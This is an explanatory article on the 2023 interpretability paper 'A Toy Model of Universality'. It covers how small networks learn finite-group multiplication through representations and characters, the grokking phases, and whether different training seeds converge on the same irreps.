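# "A Toy Model of Universality": Chughtai, Chan and Nanda on how neural networks learn group operations

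## Before February 2023: the universality hypothesis and a network that learned modular addition

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda asked whether neural networks trained separately on the same task learn the same internal solution. They found that all the networks they studied used algorithms from one family, but which of those algorithms a network used varied from one training run to the next.

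"A Toy Model of Universality" belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks. They study a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to work out what procedure it uses to turn inputs into outputs. This is slow and mostly manual, so they tend to study one network, often a small one. For instance, Wang and colleagues' 2022 analysis of how a language model picks out the indirect object of a sentence covered only GPT-2 small. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda investigated whether such findings hold for other networks.

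### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property that a network encodes, such as the presence of a curve at a certain angle in a picture. A circuit is a set of connected weights that compute with features.

An early test came from Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, who trained four copies of an image classifier from four different random starting points. The copies reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers then took each unit in one network and looked for the unit in another whose activity over the same images correlated with it best. In the first layer the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. So some features recurred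 across networks and others had no obvious counterpart. (A missing counterpart for one unit does not always mean a missing feature, since groups of units in two networks sometimes covered the same ground while dividing it up differently.)

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) listed universality as the last of three "speculative claims" about neural networks in *Zoom In*, an essay that set out much of the programme for this style of interpretability. They had found curve detectors in four differently designed vision networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), along with detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse detail. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that studies relying on correlation can mistake different features for the same one, since a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same pictures. They wanted someone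 to characterise several features properly, find them in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features and reuse it across models. If it mostly fails, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Chughtai and colleagues argued that lessons from small networks carry over to the large ones people use if universality holds, and that otherwise the field should put its effort into automated tools that work directly on large networks.

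A toy task can avoid the correlation problem if mathematics supplies a list of candidate features in advance. Researchers can then look for each candidate in each network, instead of only comparing networks with one another. Group composition, the task of predicting the product ab from two elements a and b of a finite group, has such a list.

Physicists also use the word "universality" to describe systems that behave alike at large scale despite different microscopic details. Kadanoff (2014), in *Innovations in Statistical Physics*, gives the example of a magnet and a boiling liquid, which follow the same laws near their critical points. The 2023 paper does not use this theory.

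### Groups, representations and characters

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity, written e) must leave every element unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. A finite group has finitely many elements.

Addition modulo n is the simplest example. The elements are the numbers 0 to n−1, the "product" ab is the remainder when a+b is divided by n, and the identity is 0. A richer example is S5, whose elements are the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Multiplying two elements means carrying out one reordering after the other, and the order of multiplication matters. Swapping the first two places of ABCDE and then the second and third gives BCADE, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

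A representation ρ assigns each group element g an invertible square matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b), which means that multiplying the matrices reproduces the group's multiplication. (Machine-learning writers also use "representation" for a network's internal activity, but here it always has the mathematical sense.) For addition modulo n, one representation sends each number x to the rotation of the plane by the angle ωx, where ω = 2πk/n and the frequency k is a whole number. Rotating by ωa and then by ωb is the same as rotating by ω(a+b), and adding n to x adds k full turns, which leaves the rotation unchanged.

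For S5 the obvious choice is the 5×5 matrices that shuffle the five coordinates of a vector. This representation contains a smaller one, because every shuffle leaves a vector with five equal coordinates unchanged. Splitting off that direction leaves the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which is irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split further. By Maschke's theorem, every representation of a finite group splits into irreducible representations, or irreps, so in a suitable basis all its matrices have the same arrangement of smaller blocks along the diagonal, one block per irrep. Each finite group has only finitely many irreps, and these are the candidate features. S5 has seven, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 (the squares of these add up to 120, the size of the group). One of the two one-dimensional irreps is trivial and sends everything to 1. The other, the sign irrep,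 sends a reordering to +1 if it is built from an even number of swaps and to −1 if the number is odd.

A representation is faithful if different elements always get different matrices. The sign irrep of S5 is far from faithful, since it sends 60 elements to +1 and the other 60 to −1. Rotations can also fail to be faithful. For example, modulo 6 with frequency 2, the numbers 0 and 3 both give no rotation. When the modulus n is prime, every frequency from 1 to n−1 is faithful.

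The character of a representation is the trace of its matrices, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. A rotation by ωx has cos(ωx) for both diagonal entries, so its character is 2cos(ωx). For the standard irrep of S5, the character of a reordering is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. That gives 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap, and −1 for any reordering that moves all five objects.

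In both cases the identity has the largest value, for a reason that applies to every finite group. Take a group with n elements and a representation by d×d matrices. Raising any element g to the nth power gives the identity, so ρ(g)ⁿ is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of ρ(g) (a factor by which the matrix stretches or turns some direction) therefore satisfies λⁿ = 1. The solutions, called roots of unity, lie on the circle of radius 1 in the complex plane, so none has a real part above 1. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed d. It equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1. Since ρ(g)ⁿ is the identity matrix, that happens only when ρ(g) is itself the identity matrix. If the representation is faithful, only the identity element has trace d. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's proposed algorithm depends on this fact, since abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c is the right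 answer.

### Grokking and modular addition

Networks were learning group multiplication a year before anyone described it in these terms. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind modern language models) to fill in missing entries of multiplication tables, including those of modular addition and S5. The network received each element as an abstract symbol, without a number's decimal digits or a permutation's layout, so it could learn the structure only from how the symbols combined.

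On division modulo 97, with half the table used for training, the network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training entries within 1,000 steps. Surprisingly, it stayed near chance on the unseen entries until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get them right. Power and colleagues named this grokking, meaning sudden success on unseen examples long after a network has memorised the training examples. They also plotted the output weights and saw hints of what the networks had learned. The plots showed circular shapes for modular addition and clusters of points for S5. Each cluster was a coset, the set formed by multiplying every element of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one) by one fixed element.

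Others soon found grokking in tasks other than learning multiplication tables. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and traced it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression.

In January 2023 Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network was computing. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and found a procedure that runs on waves:

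1. The input weights act as a lookup table that turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b into cos(ωb) and sin(ωb), for a few frequencies.
2. The middle of the network combines these into cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and into sin(ω(a+b)) by the matching identity.
3. The output weights turn the result into cos(ω(a+b−c)) for every candidate answer c, and add up the contributions of the different frequencies.

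The sum is the logit of c, the score the network gives c before the scores are converted to probabilities. A cosine peaks when its argument is zero, so c = a+b has the highest logit. In the terms of the previous section, the sines and cosines are the entries of rotation matrices, the second step multiplies two rotations, and the final cosine is, up to a factor of 2, a character.

The network used five of 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. Ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see what depends on it, gives stronger evidence. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. The evidence for the second step, the multiplication,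 is weaker. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, a simple formula in one frequency explained over 85% of the variation, and replacing those neurons with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. The formula fits the neurons' outputs well but doesn't show how the neurons produce them.

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could watch it form during training. They tracked how well the network would perform with only its five final frequencies, and how well it would perform on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data) the network memorised. From then until about epoch 9,400 the wave circuit grew steadily, with no visible effect on test accuracy. Performance on unseen pairs rose sharply only after that, as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably drove the change, because the wave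 circuit can produce the answers with smaller weights than memorisation requires. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, although the division run of Power and colleagues had no weight decay.

A small example shows why the network uses several frequencies. In addition modulo 5 with a = 2 and b = 4, the correct answer is 6 − 5 = 1. We can score each candidate c by the character 2cos(ω(a+b−c)), where ω = 2πk/5.

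| Candidate c | a+b−c modulo 5 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| **1 (correct)** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |

Either frequency alone gives the correct answer the highest score. But its neighbours 0 and 2 score fairly close to it under frequency 1, as do 3 and 4 under frequency 2. Because these near misses differ, adding the two sets of scores cancels them and increases the correct answer's lead from 1.38 to 5. Doubling the frequency-1 scores would increase the lead only to 2.76. Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way (exponentiating each score, then dividing by the total) gives the correct answer about 64% under frequency 1 alone and 97% under both.

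The need for more than one frequency is much greater modulo 113, because with any single frequency some wrong answer scores within about 0.003 of the right one. With frequency 14, these are the answers that are off by 8, where the cosine is 0.998. Adding frequency 35 solves this, since its cosine for those answers is −0.990. The cosines for both frequencies are close to 1 for answers that are off by 16, but the cosine for frequency 52 is negative for those answers.

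Since any frequency works and a handful is enough, many different sets of frequencies will do. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with four more seeds (the seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights). All four networks ran the same algorithm, but on different sets of frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31; 40, 44 and 53; 31, 45, 49 and 52; and 17, 32, 42 and 51. No two of the five networks, counting the original, had more than one frequency in common.

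This is weak evidence against the universality hypothesis, because modular addition with a prime modulus is a poor test of it. If every number x is renamed 3x modulo 113, the addition table remains correct, but a wave of frequency 14 in the new names is a wave of frequency 42 in the old ones. For a network whose inputs are arbitrary symbols, all the frequencies are equally good, so there is no reason to expect different seeds to settle on the same ones. The irreps of S5 differ in dimension and in whether they are faithful, and these differences could in principle lead networks trained on S5 to converge on the same irreps.

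## February 2023: the proposed algorithm and the evidence from one network

Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm that works for any finite group. They named it group composition via representations, or GCR. Given a representation ρ and two group elements a and b, it has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them. Because ρ is a representation, the result is ρ(ab).
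3. Give each candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), which is the character of abc⁻¹.

For example, take the standard irrep of S5, whose character is the number of objects left in place, minus one. Suppose a swaps the first two objects and b swaps the second and third. The right answer, c = ab, makes abc⁻¹ the identity and scores 4. The wrong answer c = a scores 2, because aba⁻¹ is a single swap. The wrong answer "change nothing" scores 1, because ab leaves two objects in place.

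The right answer always gets the highest score, but other answers tie with it unless ρ is faithful. Under the sign irrep, for example, all 60 permutations with the same parity as ab get the highest score. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that every irrep of S5 with more than one dimension is faithful. Any one of those five irreps would therefore be enough to solve the task.

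The wave procedure that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition is a special case of GCR in which the matrices are rotations. A network can run GCR on several irreps and add up the scores, as the modular addition network did with its frequencies.

Steps 1 and 3 are easy for a neural network. For step 1, the input weights can store a table of matrices. The trace in step 3 is a sum of products of entries (16 products for 4×4 matrices). One factor in each product comes from ρ(c⁻¹), which is fixed for each c, so the output weights can store it. Step 2 is harder because both factors change with the input, and a layer of weights can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add the results. The neurons in the middle of the network have to do the multiplication.

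The core idea came from Sam Marks. A conversation with him and Joe Benton at a party started the project. Nanda then developed Marks's version into the complete algorithm and showed that a single faithful representation is enough.

### The main network and its two irreps

Chughtai and colleagues looked for GCR in detail in one network trained on S5. They chose a symmetric group partly because the order in which two elements are multiplied can change the result, unlike in modular addition, and partly because every finite group is a subgroup of some symmetric group (Cayley's theorem).

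The network is simpler than the transformer used for modular addition. Two separate tables turn a and b into 256 numbers each. These feed a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and a final set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into 120 logits, one per element of S5. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Everything before the ReLU is linear, so each neuron's input is the sum of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b.

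The researchers trained the network with weight decay for 250,000 epochs on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tested it on the rest. It grokked, and its final test loss was 2.38×10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9998% for the right answer.

The trained network used only two of S5's six non-trivial irreps, sign and standard. Chughtai and colleagues call these its key representations, meaning the irreps whose characters measurably contribute to its outputs. The four it did not use are the product of sign and standard, two irreps of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6.

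The table below shows what sign adds in a network that also uses a faithful irrep. It groups the candidates c by the kind of reordering that abc⁻¹ is. The characters come from Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S5* and Durham University's *Character theory*.

| abc⁻¹ | Candidates | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity (c is correct)** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
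| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the standard irrep alone, the closest competitors are the ten answers that are wrong by one swap, which score 2, while the right answer scores 4. The sign irrep separates these from the right answer because a single swap changes parity. With both irreps, the closest competitors are the answers that are wrong by a cycle of three, and the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3. More weight on sign would not increase this lead, because a cycle of three has the same parity as the identity.

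### How ReLU neurons multiply two signs

For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could read the whole computation directly from the weights. Its matrices are single numbers, +1 or −1, so step 2 only has to multiply two signs. Four kinds of neuron are enough:

- ReLU(sign(a) + sign(b)), active only when both are even
- ReLU(−sign(a) − sign(b)), active only when both are odd
- ReLU(sign(a) − sign(b)), active only when a is even and b is odd
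- ReLU(−sign(a) + sign(b)), active only when a is odd and b is even

In an appendix, the researchers add the four activities together with plus signs and equate the total with 2·sign(a)·sign(b). This is a slip. Exactly one of the four neurons is active in each case, so the plain sum is always 2. To get the product, one has to subtract the two neurons that respond to unequal signs:

| a | b | Equal-sign neurons | Unequal-sign neurons | Plain sum | Difference | 2·sign(a)·sign(b) |
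|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Odd | Odd | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Even | Odd | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Odd | Even | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

In the network itself, the output weights for candidate c are proportional to +sign(c⁻¹) for the equal-sign neurons and −sign(c⁻¹) for the unequal-sign neurons. The contribution to the logit of c is therefore proportional to sign(a)·sign(b)·sign(c⁻¹), which is the character of abc⁻¹ that GCR requires.

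The main network has seven sign neurons, two each of three kinds and one of the fourth. Chughtai and colleagues think the single neuron takes part in two multiplications at once. Other networks often had exactly four sign neurons. Wu and colleagues found a version with even fewer neurons in networks with an output bias (a constant added to each logit). The product of the signs equals 1 minus the total activity of the two unequal-sign neurons, so those two neurons and the bias are enough. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, also found at least two sign neurons in every network they trained.

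### Evidence from the logits and the lookup tables

The standard irrep is four-dimensional, and its circuit is much harder to read by eye. Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence that the whole network runs GCR, based on its logits, lookup tables and neurons, and on the effects of ablation.

Under GCR, the logits should be a weighted sum of characters. To test this, the researchers calculated the correlation between the network's logits and each character of abc⁻¹ over every combination of a, b and c. They call this correlation logit similarity. It was 0.509 for sign, 0.767 for standard and zero for the other four irreps. Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations can be added, and the two characters together account for 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

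A high similarity with one character would prove little by itself. Suppose a network had memorised the whole multiplication table, and gave the right answer one score and every wrong answer the same lower score. Its logits would also correlate with the characters, at d/√119 for an irrep of dimension d, which is 0.09 for sign, 0.37 for standard and 0.55 for the six-dimensional irrep. The main network has a far higher correlation with sign and none with the six-dimensional irrep.

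The remaining 15% of the variance doesn't seem to help the network. Replacing the logits with the best combination of the two characters lowered the test loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues suspect this remaining variance is a by-product of multiplying matrices imperfectly with ReLUs.

The weights into and out of the neurons also lie mostly in the spaces of two irreps, sign and standard. An irrep of dimension d has d² matrix entries, and each entry gives a list of 120 numbers, one per group element. For S5 these lists span separate spaces of 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 dimensions, which together fill all 120. A table of input weights could use any of these spaces. In random weights, each space accounts on average for a share of the variation equal to its share of the dimensions, which is 0.8% for sign and 13.3% for standard. In the trained network, sign accounts for 6.95% of the variation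 in the input weights and standard for 93.0%, which together is nearly all of it. The input tables have rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 from standard and 1 from sign. In the output weights, sign accounts for 9.58% and standard for 84.5%, with about 6% left over.

This result only partly supports step 1. It shows that the weights are built from the entries of the right matrices. But many combinations of those entries would give the same percentages, and how the neurons could multiply anything depends on which combinations they receive.

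### Evidence from the neurons and from ablation

Of the 128 neurons, seven respond only to the sign irrep, 119 respond only to the standard irrep, and two are always off. The researchers measured how much of the neurons' variance came from the entries of each of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab), of which only ρ(ab) is useful for the last step.

For the sign neurons, each of the three accounts for a third, as the circuit above implies. For example, the neuron that fires only when both inputs are even has activity ½(1 + sign(a) + sign(b) + sign(a)·sign(b)), where the three varying terms are equal in size. For the standard neurons, ρ(a) accounts for 39.6%, ρ(b) for 37.1% and ρ(ab) for only 11.3%, with 12.1% unexplained.

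Most of the standard neurons' variance therefore does not represent the product. This alone does not count against GCR, because two thirds of the sign neurons' variance is also useless and cancels when the output weights add and subtract the neurons. To test whether the small ρ(ab) part produces the network's answers, Chughtai and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss again. For comparison, a network that gave all 120 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.79.

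| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38×10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity | 0.0009 |
| Remove ρ(a), ρ(b) and the unexplained part | No change |
| Replace the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00×10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the 17 key directions in the output weights | About 2.1×10⁻⁶ |
| Keep only what is left of the output weights | 4.80 |

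Removing a ninth of the standard neurons' variance thus makes the network much worse than guessing, while removing the rest does not hurt its performance. Without the sign representation, the loss is nearly 400 times the original but still tiny. This fits the character table, because the standard representation is enough to identify the right answer and the sign representation only makes the network more confident.

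The output weights also match step 3. After a change of basis, the map from the neurons' ρ(ab) component for the standard representation to the logits is sparse and has the regular pattern expected from the trace of a product of two 4×4 matrices.

### The multiplication step

The ablations show that ρ(ab) is present in the neurons and that the outputs depend on it, but not how the neurons produce it. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the standard matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But they first isolated the part of the activity that consists of combinations of those matrices' entries, so the close match mainly confirms that all 16 entries are present.

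They worked out the multiplication itself only for sign, and expected larger matrices to work in a similar way. In an appendix they offer a recipe for multiplying two numbers x and y that are each −1, 0 or 1, as most entries of their matrices are. With s for the sum x + y and t for the difference x − y, the recipe is:

xy = [ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(−s − 1)] − [ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(−t − 1)]

The recipe is correct, but the main network can't be using it in this form. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 products of entries, which at four neurons each would need 256 neurons. Strassen's method, a faster way to multiply matrices that the researchers mention as a possibility, takes 49 products and would still need 196. The network has 119 standard neurons. The recipe also needs the constant −1 inside each ReLU, and the hidden layer has no bias to supply it. Perhaps single neurons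 serve several products at once, or perhaps the network gets ρ(ab) in some way that doesn't involve multiplying entries. (With neurons that square their input, the problem would disappear, because xy is exactly a quarter of (x + y)² − (x − y)².)

This is the largest gap in the paper's case for GCR, because without the multiplication the algorithm would only describe the network's inputs and outputs. Wu and colleagues later wrote that the 2023 account treats the ReLU computation as a black box. Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, and argued that an algorithm based on cosets explains the same evidence.

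### Three phases of training

Chughtai and colleagues also used their account to follow the network through training, with two measures adapted from the work on modular addition. Restricted loss is the loss when only the ρ(ab) parts of the neurons' activity for the two key irreps are kept, so it tracks the general solution. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those parts are removed, so it tracks memorisation. The researchers assume that memorised answers don't lie in the directions they remove.

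The training run had three partly overlapping phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 2,000).** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high. The total size of the weights peaked at the end of this phase.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 2,200 to 87,000).** Excluded loss rose, which means that the network relied less and less on memorised answers. The weights shrank and restricted loss began to fall, but test loss barely moved.
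- **Cleanup (epochs 87,000 to 120,000).** Test loss suddenly dropped, and the weights shrank sharply as the network shed what was left of the memorised solution.

The sign irrep appeared in the logits around epoch 250, in the middle of memorisation, and the standard irrep only around epoch 50,000. The sign irrep can't solve the task alone, so the network did not generalise when it appeared. Even after the standard irrep appeared, almost 40,000 more epochs passed before the test loss dropped, because the memorised answers were still interfering with the general solution. As with modular addition, the researchers attribute the removal of the memorised answers to weight decay.

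## Comparing networks across groups and seeds: weak and strong universality

The main S5 network showed what one training run can produce. To find out how typical it was, Chughtai and colleagues divided the universality hypothesis into two claims:

- **Strong universality:** the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways.
- **Weak universality:** common principles govern the solutions, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

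In their setting, the features are irreps and the circuits are the weights that compute with them. Strong universality therefore predicts that all networks trained on S5 will use the same irreps, while weak universality predicts only that each network will implement GCR, possibly with different irreps.

The researchers trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, for a total of 56 networks. The architectures were the one-hidden-layer network described above and the one-layer transformer from the work on modular addition. The researchers also trained the one-hidden-layer network on S5 with 50 seeds. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in logits that the characters of a network's key irreps explain.

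| Group | What its elements are | Size | Logit variation explained, eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | Numbers added modulo 113 | 113 | 92.7–98.1% |
| C118 | Numbers added modulo 118 | 118 | 96.8–98.6% |
| D59 | Rotations and reflections of a regular 59-sided polygon | 118 | 46.4–67.5% |
| D61 | The same for 61 sides | 122 | 40.9–59.5% |
| S5 | Reorderings of five objects | 120 | 39.1–84.8% |
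| S6 | Reorderings of six objects | 720 | 34.5–65.7% |
| A5 | Reorderings of five objects with an even number of swaps | 60 | 25.2–63.3% |

### Evidence for weak universality

The weights fit GCR in every group. Averaged over seeds, the spaces of a network's key irreps accounted for at least 99% of the variation in the input weights of the one-hidden-layer networks and at least 94% in the transformers. They accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the output weights of the one-hidden-layer networks and at least 97% in the transformers. The useful ρ(ab) part made up between 8% and 17% of the variation in the neurons, much as in the main network.

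These percentages are less impressive when a network has many key irreps. One network trained on A5 used all four non-trivial irreps, whose spaces fill 59 of the 60 dimensions, so random weights would score about 98%. The network scored 99%. The comparison with random weights is more informative for most of the other networks. For example, the C113 network with the most frequencies, 15, scored over 98.9% on both input tables, where random weights would score about 27%.

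Ablation gives better evidence. Excluded loss, the loss after removing the ρ(ab) parts of the key irreps, was higher than guessing would give in all 56 networks. Restricted loss, the loss after keeping only those parts, was tiny for most of the non-cyclic groups (2×10⁻⁷ on average for the one-hidden-layer S5 networks). The cyclic groups fit less well. For the C118 transformers, restriction raised the average loss from 1.7×10⁻⁷ to 0.26, and in one of them to 1.01. Restriction therefore hurt these networks' performance, contrary to the paper's caption. They still do far better than guessing, which would give a loss of 4.77, but they rely on something besides the parts kept.

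The explanation fits the logits least well. Characters explain over 92% of the variation in logits for networks trained on cyclic groups, but only 54% on average for the other 40 networks. At 84.8%, the main S5 network was therefore an unusually good fit for a network trained on a non-cyclic group.

Chughtai and colleagues again blame imperfect multiplication by the ReLUs, which leaves large amounts of ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the neurons. These overlap with the directions that carry ρ(ab), so the output weights pick up some of them too. The researchers suspect that the waves of cyclic groups separate more cleanly. They don't regard the low figures as evidence against their account, and the ablations support this view insofar as they show that the characters are enough for good performance. But with almost half the variation unexplained, the logits alone can't rule out a different algorithm.

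### Which irreps each network learned

The irreps learned varied widely between networks. On C113, the four one-hidden-layer networks learned 13, 11, 15 and 10 of the 56 possible frequencies. No frequency appeared in all four networks, and only two (22 and 34) appeared in three. Together the networks used 37 different frequencies. Four random draws of the same sizes would cover about 35 on average, so their choices overlapped no more than chance would predict.

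The counts are probably too high. Chughtai and colleagues counted an irrep as key if its correlation with the logits exceeded 0.005, a very low threshold, and many of the frequencies they list are doubles of others. One C118 network has twelve frequencies: 1, 12, 22, 31, 45, 49 and the double of each. (Frequencies k and 118−k give the same irrep, so doubling 31 gives 62, which is equivalent to 56.) Passing a wave through a ReLU produces a weaker wave at twice the frequency, so the doubles may be by-products.

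Transformers learned fewer irreps than the one-hidden-layer networks, despite having more parameters. On C113, each transformer used three or four frequencies. On S6, each used one or two irreps, compared with three to five in the one-hidden-layer networks.

For S5, the eight networks learned these irreps, listed in the order they appeared. "Standard-sign" is the product of the standard and sign irreps, and 5a and 5b are the two five-dimensional ones.

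| Seed | One-hidden-layer network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign, standard-sign, standard, 5a | Sign, standard-sign |
| 2 | Sign, standard | Sign, standard-sign |
| 3 | Sign, standard, 5b | Sign, standard |
| 4 | Sign, standard | Sign, standard |

Networks that use the same irreps can still differ. The second and fourth one-hidden-layer networks both use only the sign and standard irreps, but characters explain 84.8% of the logit variation in the second and 59.3% in the fourth. The last two transformers, however, are nearly the same on every measure in the paper.

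In the 50 further S5 runs, sign and standard were the most common irreps. Standard-sign, 5a and 5b appeared less often, all at about the same rate, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks had two key irreps, usually sign and standard, but some had more.

Chughtai and colleagues had expected that if strong universality held, networks would learn the simplest irreps. They took dimension as a rough measure of complexity. For S5 this predicted sign plus one or both of the four-dimensional irreps, which are the smallest faithful ones. Instead, networks often learned five-dimensional irreps as well. They also preferred standard to standard-sign, although the two have the same dimension and standard-sign performs better for the same total weight. Under standard-sign, an answer that is wrong by one swap scores −2 instead of 2, and the closest competitors score only 1. (With equal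 weight on the sign irrep, the right answer leads by 3 in either case, so the advantage nearly vanishes.)

Smaller irreps still showed a loose tendency to appear more often. The researchers noted that larger irreps may achieve a lower loss for the same total weight, so it is unclear which irreps are simplest for the network.

Networks also did not learn irreps strictly in order of dimension. S5 networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, even small ones that never generalised. Some small networks later dropped it, apparently to make room for a larger irrep. But one A5 network learned the five-dimensional irrep before either of the three-dimensional ones, and one S6 network never learned sign at all. When the researchers repeated the main S5 experiment with another seed, the network grokked twice. Its test loss fell once it had learned the standard irrep, levelled off while it learned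 5b around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

### How much of the variation symmetry explains

An argument that Chughtai and colleagues don't make affects how strongly each group counts against strong universality. As noted for modular addition, renaming the numbers can turn any frequency of C113 into any other, so variation between seeds was almost guaranteed for that group. All seeds could reliably learn the same set of frequencies only if every network learned all 56.

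Some networks do learn every frequency, as earlier researchers had found in one-hidden-layer networks that receive each number directly, without a trainable lookup table. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) showed that with either a lookup table or more layers, networks learn only a handful of frequencies. So whether networks trained from different seeds learn the same frequencies depends partly on a design choice that has little to do with the task.

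Symmetry also explains some of the variation in the other groups:

- In D59 and D61, renaming can turn any two-dimensional irrep into any other.
- In C118, it can turn any odd frequency into any other odd one, and likewise for even frequencies.
- In A5, it can exchange the two three-dimensional irreps.
- In S6, an unusual renaming exchanges the five-dimensional irreps in pairs.

S5 is the only one of the seven groups with no such symmetry between irreps. Every renaming of its elements that preserves multiplication comes from renaming the five objects, which leaves all the characters unchanged. Standard and standard-sign are therefore different solutions, so the even split among the four transformers is evidence against strong universality. One result from A5 is also evidence against it, since two transformers used the pair of three-dimensional irreps and another used only the four-dimensional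 one.

Networks trained on S5 are also far from equally likely to learn each irrep. Sign and standard dominate, and the six-dimensional irrep is rare or absent. These results are still consistent with a weaker prediction, that networks trained alike will *probably* learn certain features.

### The lessons that Chughtai and colleagues drew

They first concluded that reverse-engineering one network is not enough to understand how networks in general perform a task. They had found two of six possible circuits in the main S5 network. They recommended "robustness checks" in many models and thought these checks might matter for audits that rely on interpretability. As a starting point they suggested MultiBERTs, a set of language models that differ only in their seeds. Researchers could look for the circuit that picks out indirect objects in GPT-2 small and see how many versions of it exist.

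Chughtai, Chan and Nanda were more hopeful about the "periodic table" of features that Olah and colleagues had proposed. If networks draw their features from a limited set, researchers could catalogue that set by studying many models, even if no single model contains every feature. The irreps of a group are such a catalogue. They still saw automated tools as a fallback in case universality fails more broadly.

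The toy task makes the catalogue look easier to compile than it would be elsewhere, because mathematicians had already listed all the irreps. The paper's appendix says that studying many models let the researchers observe "all the different mechanisms" used for the task. This seems to conflict with the fact that they never saw the six-dimensional irrep in 50 runs, though they may have meant all the mechanisms their networks used rather than all six possible ones. Someone without the list could not have known that a sixth was missing, and an irrep that appears in 5% of runs has about an 8% chance of not appearing in any of 50.

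### Later tests on modular addition

In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that even modular addition had two solutions, which they named the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the inputs a and b on a circle, but the Clock adds their angles while the Pizza averages their positions. The solution a transformer learned seemed to depend on details such as whether it could adjust its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. If so, even weak universality was in doubt.

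McCracken and colleagues argued that these solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They trained one- to four-layer networks of both architectures on many moduli. When they renamed the inputs so that each neuron's frequency became 1, neurons from the different architectures looked alike.

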